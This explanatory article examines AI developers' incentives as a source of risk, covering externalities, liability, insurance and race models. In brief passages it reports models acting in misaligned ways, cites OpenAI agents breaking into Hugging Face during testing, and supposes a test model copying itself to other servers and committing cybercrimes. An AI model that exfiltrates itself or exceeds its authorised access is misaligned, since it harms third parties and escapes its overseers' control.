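# AI companies as a source of risk: how developers' incentives enter the threat models of AI governance

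## What it means to treat a developer as a source of risk

Developer risk is risk that arises from the decisions and incentives of the company building an artificial intelligence (AI) system, whether or not anyone there intends harm. The term is used in AI governance, the study of the laws, institutions and company practices that steer how people build and use AI. It applies above all to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many people in the field count these companies among the main sources of danger from AI, because they can gain money, influence or an advantage over competitors from choices that leave others worse off. Others worry more about external threats, which come from actors outside the developer, such as criminals, terrorists, rival states, or thieves who copy a model's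 weights (the numbers that make up a trained model and are enough to run it). This disagreement affects policy, because people who worry mainly about outsiders want developers to be strong and well guarded, whereas those concerned about the developers themselves want other people to have a say in what they do.

### The developer in the threat model

A threat model is a statement of who or what could cause harm, by what route, and with what means and motives. Security engineers write one before choosing a computer system's defences, to decide which attacks the system must withstand. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) recommend that AI companies adopt a similar habit, which they call a security mindset: taking the attacker's point of view, looking for ways to make the system fail, and planning for the worst case as well as the average one.

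In the most familiar threat models for AI, the developer defends against outsiders who misuse an AI system, meaning that they deliberately use it to cause harm. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Aum Shinrikyo, the cult whose members released poison gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed 13 people. A group with the same motive today might ask a chatbot for chemical or biological knowledge that its members lack, and it would have to get past any safeguards the developer had put on the model. In other threat models, the developer defends against the AI system itself. Anthropic describes this risk in the prospectus it published in October 2026 ahead of its initial public offering (IPO). The first of the prospectus's 88 risk factors, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, is that the company's models have behaved in unintended and misaligned ways, including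 harmful actions that nobody directed.

An analyst who treats a developer as a source of risk examines its motives, means and opportunity, as with any other threat actor. Its motives are ordinary: revenue, market share, investors' expectations, prestige, and often a belief that the technology is safer in its own hands than in a rival's. It has greater means than most outsiders because it holds the computers, the staff, the test results and, before anyone else, its newest models. It also has the opportunity, because it can create risk through authorised business decisions, whereas a terrorist would have to get past safeguards. The company decides when to train a model, which dangers to test for, whether a bad result is a reason to wait, and what to tell the public. It can also use a model internally before release, a practice called internal deployment, and outsiders may never learn of it.

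A safeguard that a developer operates may stop outsiders without restraining the developer, which can weaken, postpone or disable it. An analyst who treats the developer as a source of risk therefore has to find out who could make the developer keep the safeguard in place.

Developer risk and external threats also overlap, since many attacks would need both a person who wants to do harm and a company that released the tool with weak safeguards. Anthropic's accounts contain a mild example of the tension between revenue and safeguards. *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test* (Grandhi, 2026) reports the company's estimate that customers who broke its policies brought in 5 to 7% of its revenue between January and September 2026. Anthropic cut them off in August, so the figure is better evidence of how much revenue it stood to lose by enforcing its policies than of a failure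 to enforce them. These customers were not necessarily dangerous. According to Mint, they probably include other AI laboratories that trained their own models on the output of Anthropic's models.

### Malice, carelessness and incentives

AI developers normally want their systems to work, unlike the attacker in a security engineer's threat model, who wants the system to fail. Anyone who treats developers as a source of risk therefore needs to specify the accusation against them. Critics often conflate three claims: that people at these companies mean harm, that they are careless, and that they mean well but face incentives that produce harm.

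Accusing a developer of malice requires evidence of intent, such as an order to conceal a known danger or a plan to use AI against an elected government. The natural remedy is to prosecute or remove the people responsible. Little of the risk literature accuses existing developers of malice, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, lists corporations among the actors who might deliberately misuse AI. Arguments about concentration of power also depend partly on what future leaders might want.

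Carelessness means skipping precautions that a competent developer would take. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a case at OpenAI, where researchers were training a model to give helpful, uplifting responses. While tidying the code, they accidentally flipped the sign of the reward, the number that determines which outputs training reinforces. The model produced hateful and sexually explicit text overnight before anyone halted it. This mistake could have happened without competition from a rival. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite the 1979 anthrax leak from a laboratory in Sverdlovsk, which killed at least 66 people. The Soviet military ran the laboratory under no significant competitive pressure, and investigators blamed a procedural failure and poor maintenance. Such cases suggest that removing the profit motive would not eliminate developer risk. The usual remedies for carelessness are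 staff training, internal checks and a culture in which employees can raise problems without fear.

The incentive claim is that competent and decent people can each make a choice that is sensible from their own position and still produce a result that is bad for everyone else. Most of the literature on developer risk makes this claim. Hendrycks and colleagues grant that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic "genuinely care about safety", but predict that competition will override this concern. They cite the history of the two companies as evidence. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and adopted a "capped-profit" structure in 2019 when it needed capital to keep up with richer rivals. Some of its safety-minded staff then left to found Anthropic, which eventually also decided that it had to sell products. This history fits the prediction, but two companies taking the same path do not show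 that values have no effect. Hendrycks and colleagues go too far when they write that such values "do not stand a chance", because a company can commercialise and still be more careful than its competitors.

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) suggest distinguishing carelessness from bad incentives by asking whether harm would become much less likely if one person or organisation behaved differently. If the risk would stay about the same because whoever came next would face the same pressures, they call the cause structural. They compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

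Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in early 2018. Investigators found that the car's vision system, which commentators had first blamed, detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than competitors' vehicles, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the self-driving unit. The engineers meant no harm and can fairly be called careless, but a more careful team would have faced the same pressures from the chief executive and the market. Zwetsloot and Dafoe conclude that better engineering alone would not have been enough. They propose regulation and legal liability, which change the pressures on every company at once.

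Some safety researchers dislike this framing because it seems to excuse people. In the discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, an online post about risks to human survival (x-risk), Rohin Shah remarks that the word "structural" suggests no specific person or organisation was in the wrong, whereas people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes even though they call them accidents. The worry is fair, but explaining harm by incentives doesn't settle whether anyone is to blame. The law has long recognised recklessness and negligence as categories between intent and pure accident, and a manager who responds to a bad incentive can be guilty of either. The incentive explanation adds a prediction that if the manager is replaced but the incentive remains, something similar is likely to happen again.

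The claim that a developer's incentives create risk needs evidence that the incentives exist, that decision-makers respond to them, and that their response raises the risk. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) treat organisational failure and competitive deployment as separate pathways to disaster, and warn that support for one step of a pathway is not support for the whole. Evidence that AI companies want money is easy to find, but by itself it proves little about whether they create risk.

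### Developers in the taxonomies of AI risk

In 2019, analysts mostly divided the risks of AI into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, the person who misused the technology or the system that behaved unexpectedly, and so towards remedies aimed at users and engineers. They added structural risk, which includes the effect of AI on the situations in which people make decisions, as when better surveillance makes a nuclear power fear for its missiles. It also includes the effect of existing markets and institutions on how people build AI, and this is where the company appears, as one decision-maker among many under pressure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thank OpenAI and an Oxford institute for institutional support, so their work had some support from the industry it describes.

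*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts risks by accountability: whose actions led to the harm, whether those actors were unified, and whether they acted deliberately. It borrows the fault tree method from safety engineering, which starts from a disaster and divides its possible causes until every case is covered. This gives six types of risk. In the first, responsibility is so diffuse that no single institution is to blame, as in the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many firms interacted and wiped over a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. The other five are impacts larger than the creators expected, impacts worse than they expected, willful indifference by the creators, use as a weapon by criminals, and use as a weapon by states. Three of the six therefore concern what the creators failed to foresee or care about, and only the two kinds of weaponisation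 require anyone to intend harm.

Their story for willful indifference raises many of the points in the later debate. A fictional firm, X-corp, automatically tests variations of its product and keeps whatever wins users. The process learns to make users cause problems for one another that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees complain, but the company never finds it convenient to change a profitable strategy. One of them brings in an outside auditor, who cannot make sense of the system. No law requires X-corp to make it intelligible, the auditor finds no fault, and the company keeps growing. The story is not evidence, but it shows how a company can do harm through inattention that happens to be profitable.

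In the same year, Hendrycks and colleagues named four sources of catastrophic risk: malicious use, which is intentional; the AI race, which is structural because it arises from the environment in which companies and states compete; organisational risks, which are accidental; and rogue AIs, a danger internal to the technology. Separating incentives from carelessness is clearer than using the older word "accident", though the line between them is less firm than the list suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues use the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster to show that catastrophe can happen without competition, but they then describe a launch culture at NASA in which keeping up the pace took priority over safety, so pressure can also come from within an organisation. They also judge, without offering a measurement, that a failure to stop AI races would be the most likely cause of an existential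 catastrophe, one from which humanity could not recover.

The largest collection of such lists is *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), from a team based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its March 2026 version holds 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, sorted into 24 subdomains. Two subdomains bear directly on developers. "Competitive dynamics" covers AI developers or state-like actors racing for strategic or economic advantage, which makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. "Power centralization" covers the concentration of power and resources among those who own or have access to powerful AI. This second definition stresses unequal benefits and is narrower than the fear that a company might escape political control entirely.

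In the MIT AI Risk Repository, Slattery and colleagues attribute 42% of the risks they could classify to the decisions or actions of AI systems and 38% to those of humans. The human category includes both terrorists and chief executives, so the figure doesn't show how much of the literature blames developers. They found that 13% of the risks arise before a model's deployment and 62% after it, and they think this imbalance may hide threats from development itself. They did not record how likely or severe any risk is, so their counts measure only how often people have written about it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has since collected ratings from 272 specialists. Policymakers' attention is also uneven. When the repository team used a language model to check a large set of governance documents against the same 24 subdomains, power centralization was among those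 that the fewest documents covered.

The taxonomies disagree about whether developers' behaviour is a separate source of risk, which affects how to weigh it against other threats. Hendrycks and colleagues list races and organisational failures as sources of risk alongside malicious use. Grey and Segerie call race dynamics and corporate indifference "risk amplifiers", conditions that make misuse and every other danger more likely. The second description seems closer to how harm occurs. Haste rarely injures anyone directly; it leads a company to release a model that a criminal then uses, or that goes wrong by itself. If so, giving more weight to developer risk does not mean giving less to external threats, and a measure that slows a race could reduce both.

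### The industry in late 2026

The best-known frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, now part of the rocket company SpaceX, along with Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. Anthropic's finances are the easiest to examine, because Anthropic (2026) filed for a listing on the Nasdaq exchange on 26 October. Its revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $4.59 billion in 2025, according to the newsletter *The AI Landscape* (2026), and reached $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic's landmark IPO* (2026) reports an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of the year and a net loss of $80.7 billion, most of it an accounting charge on convertible bonds. It expects the listing before Thanksgiving. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit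 company that must by law balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose, and its founders will keep a majority of most shareholder votes. Mint reports that the company has $900.9 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, but Grandhi notes that its customers often have no long-term contract. Models less than six months old earned more than 80% of revenue in the September quarter, so a long pause between releases would be expensive. OpenAI has put off its own listing to 2027 and now seeks about $20 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to a Financial Times report cited in *The AI Landscape*. SpaceX listed in June at $1.77 trillion, and Google's parent company and Meta have traded publicly for years.

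### Seven mechanisms

A company that would bear only part of the damage from an accident has reason to underinvest in safety, spending less on prevention than the public would want. The rest of the damage is an externality, a harm that falls on people other than those whose decision caused it. Race dynamics, the pressure on competitors to move faster or take less care than each would choose alone, add to the cost of safety because a developer that stops to test may lose customers to one that doesn't. Self-assessment creates a conflict of interest, since the company tests its own model and gains if the results support releasing it. Many developers commit in advance to a frontier safety policy that names the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them, but they can rewrite it when it becomes burdensome. Outsiders have difficulty correcting these problems because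 the developer holds most of the evidence about what its systems can do and what has gone wrong with them. Governments could demand that evidence and set standards, which gives companies a reason to influence the rules, in the extreme case to the point of regulatory capture, where regulators serve the industry they are meant to govern. Concentration of power could disable every remedy for the other problems, since a company whose AI systems did enough of the work of an economy or a state might no longer have to answer to courts, regulators or voters.

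## Why a company may spend less on safety than society would want

The externality argument applies even to a company with no competitors. A developer deciding whether to test a model for another month will count wages, computing and delayed sales. It has less reason to count the harm an accident would do to people who never bought anything from it, unless a court, a regulator or its customers make it pay.

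The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) includes underinvestment in safety among the market failures that make AI risk hard to manage. Bengio and colleagues write that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many potential harms fall on third parties. For example, when someone uses AI to make sexual imagery of a person without their consent, the victim suffers psychological and social harm that the product's price doesn't reflect. Bengio and colleagues argue from economic reasoning and don't estimate how much developers underspend.

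*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* includes an extreme version of this argument from an anonymous specialist. A developer whose AI could automate the whole economy would stand to gain trillions of dollars, but nobody would hold the developer liable if that AI caused human extinction. Extinction is an unusual externality because the company's executives and their families would die too, but they would bear only a tiny share of the loss while having a large share of the possible profits.

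Benefits can also spill over to people who don't pay for them. If AI helps researchers find a cure, the developer will collect only a fraction of what the cure is worth, so it may have too little reason to build useful systems as well as to make them safe. This complicates any claim that companies build too much AI, but it doesn't excuse a company for refusing a precaution whose cost, including any benefits it delays, is less than the harm it prevents.

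### The judgment-proof problem

Courts can order a company to compensate the people it harms. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explains why this may not deter a company from risking a very large disaster. Someone is judgment proof if they cannot pay the full damages a court awards. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. The most the utility can lose in an accident is $100 million. It may therefore build a plant that society would be better off without, and spend too little on running it safely.

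To put this formally, let x be the amount a company spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of care, H the harm an accident would do, and A the company's assets. Society would want the company to choose the x that minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

x + p(x)·H

The company, however, can never pay more than A. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the cost that it would actually minimise, which in these symbols is:

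x + p(x)·min(H, A)

If A is smaller than H, the company stops spending on safety too early. It stops when another dollar would reduce its own expected loss by only a dollar, even though that dollar would still prevent H/A dollars of expected harm.

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer worth $200 billion could spend $3 billion on a measure that cuts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The measure would prevent $5 billion in expected harm (half a percent of $1 trillion), so society would gain $2 billion after the cost. But the company can lose at most $200 billion, so the measure would save it only $1 billion in expected losses, and it declines to spend the $3 billion. Under these assumptions, the company would need at least $600 billion at stake for the measure to pay for itself.

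Some developers now pass that threshold, at least on paper. At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI is seeking, its owners could lose more than the cost of the disaster in the example. Much of that value is expected future profit, which victims could never collect, but the fear of losing it can still make a company careful.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) makes a similar point. He works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though he states that it did not fund the research. He asked whether a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover, would bankrupt the main developers. He concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon would survive, that several startups would probably go bankrupt, and that OpenAI and Anthropic might survive by raising more capital. OpenAI and Anthropic have since grown so much that a bill this size looks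 less threatening. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash to cover an accident. He admits that this is an intuition, but it fits his broader view that judgment-proofness is not the industry's main problem.

Even a company that could pay for a disaster has less reason to prevent one if it doubts it would have to pay. If the developer in the example could afford the full $1 trillion but had only a 50% chance of having to pay after a disaster, the measure would save it $2.5 billion on average, less than it costs, so the developer would still decline. The chance of paying would have to be at least 60%. Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI. Victims may struggle to connect an injury to a particular design choice, especially as companies don't publish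 everything about how they manage risk. Responsibility may also be divided between the developer, the firm that built a product on its model, and the user. A company could also hope for a government bailout. Trout thinks this plausible for an industry that politicians regard as vital to national security, although he notes that the disaster might provoke a backlash instead.

### What customers and publicity can do

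Besides the risk of lawsuits, developers have a commercial reason to be careful. Businesses don't want to buy an AI system that embarrasses them, and a developer can charge more for a reliable one. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a single company that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a customer-service chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency suffers, while the developer loses no reputation and owes no damages. The developer still has a reason to make the model safer, because a safer model saves the agencies money and lets the developer negotiate a higher fee.

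The developer in Tsoy's model may still invest too little. It pays for safety before bargaining over its fee, so it may not receive the full value of that investment. For instance, a developer that could recover only half of its customers' savings would not spend $60 million on an improvement that saved them $100 million. The agencies, by contrast, generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because they compete with one another. Tsoy's results are theoretical and cover only lower-impact errors, not catastrophic risks.

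That restriction matters because the market works best when the victim is also the customer. Shavell notes that buyers who know a product is risky will pay less for it, which gives the seller a motive to reduce the risk even without a lawsuit. For example, AI models tend to state false information as fact. This annoys paying users and keeps banks and hospitals from relying on the models, so a developer that fixed it would gain a large advantage. Trout expects companies to put considerable effort into such problems without any new law.

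He is more worried about disasters that hurt people outside the company's market. In one of his examples, a model still in testing copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. No customer has bought the model yet, so none can demand a refund or switch to another supplier.

Customers have trouble accounting for rare disasters, because a careless company may go years without one and look the same as a careful company. If the harm is delayed, the managers who saved money by skipping a precaution may have left before anyone notices. If the harm is hard to trace, as when a criminal plans an attack with an AI model but leaves no record of using it, the developer may lose neither money nor reputation.

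Publicity can protect third parties. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face was not the buyer of a faulty product, yet the incident gave AI companies a stronger commercial interest in safety and security. The incident was visible and quick, and investigators could identify whose agents were responsible. A company that reacts to this kind of pressure has more reason to prevent another public embarrassment than to pay for research into a danger that might not appear for years.

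Trout finds some evidence of this neglect in a survey of machine-learning researchers, 70% of whom wanted safety research to have more or much more priority. When the question also gave biased AI decisions as an example of a safety problem, about as many wanted more priority, but fewer wanted "much more". Trout infers that companies particularly neglect catastrophic risks. The survey supports this only weakly because it recorded researchers' opinions about priorities, not company spending.

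### Strict liability and near misses

Strict liability would require a developer to pay for the harm it causes, however careful it has been. Under a negligence rule, it would pay only if it had taken less care than it should have. With strict liability, victims do not have to prove carelessness in a technology that few outsiders understand. Strict liability also discourages a company from starting a project whose risks exceed its benefits, because even a careful company would have to pay for an accident. But it cannot make a company pay money it does not have. The developer in the worked example declined the measure even though it was strictly liable.

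Shavell found that a negligence rule can encourage more care from a company that cannot pay in full, because a company that takes proper care is not liable. Suppose a court would regard the $3 billion measure as part of proper care. Buying it would then remove the company's entire 1% chance of losing everything, instead of halving it. The measure would be worth buying for a company with at least $300 billion at stake, rather than $600 billion, but still not for the developer with $200 billion.

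This comparison depends partly on whether care costs money. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that Shavell's analysis treats care as a non-monetary cost. If care costs money, a company that spends more on it has less left to lose in an accident, which makes care slightly cheaper than it appears. The effect is small when accidents are unlikely. In the example, it lowers the threshold under strict liability from $600 billion to about $597 billion.

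Negligence liability is hard to apply to frontier AI because standards are still changing. A court would have to decide what proper care was for a new kind of system, possibly with little evidence beyond what the developer and its competitors normally did. A company that took proper care also wouldn't be liable for any harm its system still caused, so negligence liability may not stop it from building something too risky to build at all.

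The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages when an AI system causes limited harm that could easily have been far worse. This sum, added to the victim's compensation, would make the developer pay for the larger risk, which ordinary damages cannot cover.

This could succeed in the worked example, where the company currently ignores $800 billion of the possible harm, or $8 billion in expectation at a 1% chance. Suppose the same flaw has a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident that does $100 million in damage. If a court would award $80 billion in punitive damages after that accident, the company would face an extra expected cost of $8 billion, equal to the expected harm it had been ignoring. If the $3 billion measure also halves the chance of the smaller accident, it would save the company about $5 billion in expectation, so the company would buy it.

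The calculation works only because the small accident and the disaster have the same cause and the same remedy. The scheme would not cover a disaster that came without warning, or one whose warnings nobody recognised. Judges and juries would also need to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct and keep them in some proportion to the actual harm, but the award in the example is 800 times the harm. A company that could face an $80 billion award would also have a strong reason to conceal near misses.

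### When insurance reduces risk

A company that cannot pay for a disaster has little reason to insure against it. Shavell imagines someone with $30,000 in assets who might cause $100,000 in harm. If they bought full cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victim. Governments can address this by requiring insurance, as most American states do for car owners.

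If the developer in the example had to insure against the entire $1 trillion loss, a fair premium would be $10 billion without the safety measure and $5 billion with it. The company would then spend $3 billion on safety to save $5 billion in premiums, as society would want. But this works only if the insurer can tell whether the company has taken the measure. If it can't, the premium is the same either way, and the company no longer has even its own $200 billion at risk, so it could end up less careful than it was without insurance. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear the loss.

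Shavell notes that an insurer can easily check whether a nuclear utility has installed a safety device, but may find it hard to judge how well the utility trains its operators. Much of a frontier developer's care is similarly hard to judge. An inspector can confirm that the company has installed a filter for dangerous requests, but would find it harder to tell whether researchers followed up a worrying result.

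Shavell finds that when insurers cannot see how careful a company is, it may be better to require companies to own a minimum amount of assets, so that their own money is at risk. But for a danger as large as the one in the example, only a few of the richest companies could meet that requirement, and it would shut out smaller ones that might have been more careful.

Insurers also lack the money to cover the largest disasters. According to Trout, American property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion, so a single $1 trillion policy would put almost all of it at risk. With a more realistic $20 billion policy on top of the developer's own assets, the expected saving from the safety measure would rise only from $1 billion to $1.1 billion. Existing policies probably cover most small accidents that AI causes, but insurers have begun to add exclusions for AI, and they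 almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure.

Evidence from other industries is mixed on whether insurers make their clients safer. Trout cites Judson Boomhower's work on drilling as evidence that compulsory insurance can help where companies might otherwise go bankrupt and leave the damage to others. Car insurers have also jointly funded an institute that tests how well vehicles protect people in crashes. But Trout also cites Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia, who found strong evidence of moral hazard among insured drivers, and Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that insurers hired lawyers who concealed damaging information about their clients' security failures. This reduced the clients' liability but increased the risk of harm.

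Trout concludes that insurers are more likely to reduce risk when they specialise in an industry, have a few large clients, and could lose too much in one accident to wait for claims and learn from them. Clear, strict liability also helps, because insurers then gain less from legal manoeuvres and more from preventing accidents. Insurers are less effective at reducing risk when they compete by underpricing it or accept paperwork as proof of safety.

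For frontier AI, he recommends compulsory insurance for catastrophic accidents only, through one specialised insurer that the developers ideally own together. Each company would then have a reason to watch the others, because it would share the cost of their accidents. He would not let a company meet the requirement through an insurer it alone owned. His employer might benefit from wider demand for AI insurance, but the design addresses weaknesses he found in other industries.

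A specialised insurer could also help when executives underestimate the risk, a problem that larger damages wouldn't solve. If executives believed that the chance of disaster was one-tenth of its true value, they would think the $3 billion measure prevented only $500 million in harm, and would reject it even if they cared about every victim. Trout suspects that founders of technology startups are especially prone to overconfidence. An insurer would base its premium on its own estimate of the risk. That estimate could also be wrong, and Trout acknowledges that insurers struggle with dangers they have not yet imagined.

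No private insurance policy could cover human extinction. For disasters that are survivable but too large for private insurers, Trout suggests that the government act as insurer and charge developers a premium based on the risk. This would amount to a tax on dangerous development, which developers would pay whether or not a disaster happened. The government would need its own way of estimating the risk, because every developer would save money by persuading it that the risk was low.

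## How competition between developers lowers precaution

When a rival is close behind, a company that delays a release to make it safer may lose sales, investors, and the chance to build the most important system first. The rival faces the same problem, so the race may add risk without changing who is ahead.

### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions lower it, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

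Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks losing to a safe rival is as bad as a disaster. A team that believes its rival would misuse the technology also has a high e, even if it doesn't dislike the rival.

Suppose that all capabilities are public and the leader is ahead of the second team by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing a level below s − d. Its chance of a successful AI would then be just under s − d. If it lets the leader win instead, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). It therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as:

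s − d ≤ s(1 − e), or equivalently s ≤ d/e

The leader chooses the highest safety level that doesn't tempt the second team to overtake it. That level is min(1, d/e), where d is the leader's lead and e is the enmity between the teams. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.6, it can raise its safety level to 0.5. If enmity is 0.3 or lower, it can take every precaution and still win.

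To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from between 0 and a maximum, m. When m is large, skill usually decides the race, because a team can gain at most one point by abandoning safety. With two teams, a lead of d has probability density 2(m − d)/m². Averaging the risk over all possible leads gives, for m of at least e:

average risk = 1 − m/(3e) + (m − e)³/(3e·m²)

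If m and the enmity e are both 1, the average risk is 2/3. Halving e reduces the risk to 5/12. Keeping e at 1 but raising m to 4 reduces it to 11/48, or about 23%.

In this version of the model, the more capable team always wins, just as it would if both teams took full precautions, so neither gains anything from the added risk. Both teams also rank a disaster as the worst possible outcome. Liability works by making a company bear the harm it does to others, but these teams already suffer from the disaster themselves and still take less than full precautions.

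### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that don't know even that. Their formulas give these average risks of disaster:

| Setting | Two teams, no capabilities known | Two teams, each knows its own | Two teams, all capabilities public | Five teams, all capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
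| m = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% | 83% |
| m = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% | 67% |
| m = 4, e = 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% | 45% |

Adding teams raises the risk when every team's capability is public, because the top two are likely to be closer together. It also raises the risk when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can make the race safer when capability matters much more than risk-taking in deciding who wins. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many opponents.

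More surprisingly, teams can take fewer precautions when they know each other's capabilities. A team with no information about capabilities has to weigh the slightly better chance of winning it gets from cutting safety against an increase in risk that is certain if it would have won anyway. At m = 4, cutting safety improves its chances so little that it takes full precautions. When capabilities are public, the leader knows whether the race is close. At m = 4, it leads by more than 1 about 56% of the time and can then be perfectly safe. In the other 44% of races, it cuts safety, often drastically.

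In the model, the harmful information is about how capable the teams are, and a team has no way to promise a level of safety and prove that it kept the promise. The result is therefore not a general argument against transparency. The model also treats all precaution as a handicap, which leaves out safety that customers pay for, so it applies only to precaution beyond what helps a company win.

### When the race has many rounds

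In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) divide the race into many rounds and ask which behaviour would spread if developers copied whoever was doing well. A safe developer pays for precautions in every round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer avoids that cost and moves at a higher speed v, but one that is always unsafe has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its winnings. A third kind of developer begins safely and then copies its opponent's last move.

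If the final prize is close and much larger than the income from any one round, the result depends on two thresholds for p. When everyone is unsafe, they reach the prize v times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − p, so they would all do better by being safe if v(1 − p) < 1, or p > 1 − 1/v. But before allowing for setbacks, an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe opponent and expects half of it against another unsafe one. A safe developer gets half the prize against a safe opponent and almost nothing against an unsafe one. Safe behaviour therefore spreads only if 3v(1 − p) < 1, or p > 1 − 1/(3v).

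If cutting corners makes development 50% faster, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, developers would all gain from being safe but drift towards being unsafe, so Han and colleagues recommend regulation. Above 78%, the danger alone is enough to make developers careful. Below 33%, Han and colleagues think regulation could do harm by delaying something useful. But they measure social welfare by developers' average payoff, so a disaster that mostly hurt bystanders could justify regulation at a far lower probability.

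Han and colleagues also include a chance that an unsafe developer is caught and loses its income for that round. This chance appears in neither threshold because one round's income is trivial compared with the final prize. A fine that is large relative to a company's quarterly revenue might fail to deter it for the same reason, if its executives believed they were about to win something much bigger. When the prize is far away, income from each round matters more, and a high enough chance of being caught keeps unsafe behaviour rare.

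A competitor that is behind is sometimes more likely to cut corners than one in a close race. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, modelled rival states that must decide whether to deploy a technology before they understand its risks. A laggard that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, waits until it has caught up. But a very hostile laggard that is not far behind will deploy without waiting, and in that case the shared risk falls if it catches up. They also find that making a technology safer can backfire, because a partial improvement may lead competitors to start using dangerous versions they had been avoiding. An AI company with a new but imperfect safeguard might likewise release a model it would otherwise have held back. The comparison with states is loose, since companies face courts and customers that states don't.

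### How people behave in a race

Models of this kind show what calculating competitors would do, but people may behave differently. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play a race in pairs, each acting as a company. Their main analysis covers 338 participants.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also had a higher immediate payoff, earning 2.4 units against a safe opponent and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each extra round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, but the winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was proportional to the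 share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

In their preregistration, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that players' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand, would predict unsafe choices. Neither of these main predictions held. The design may partly explain why the higher maximum risk didn't make players more careful. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, a player could beat a consistently safe opponent by playing Unsafe just once, which carried only a 10% chance of a setback even in the 90% group.

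The researchers then searched the data for other patterns. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. For a player who was level with their opponent and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. A player's first choice also predicted later ones.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For players who had just played Unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that these results are associations they found after their original predictions failed.

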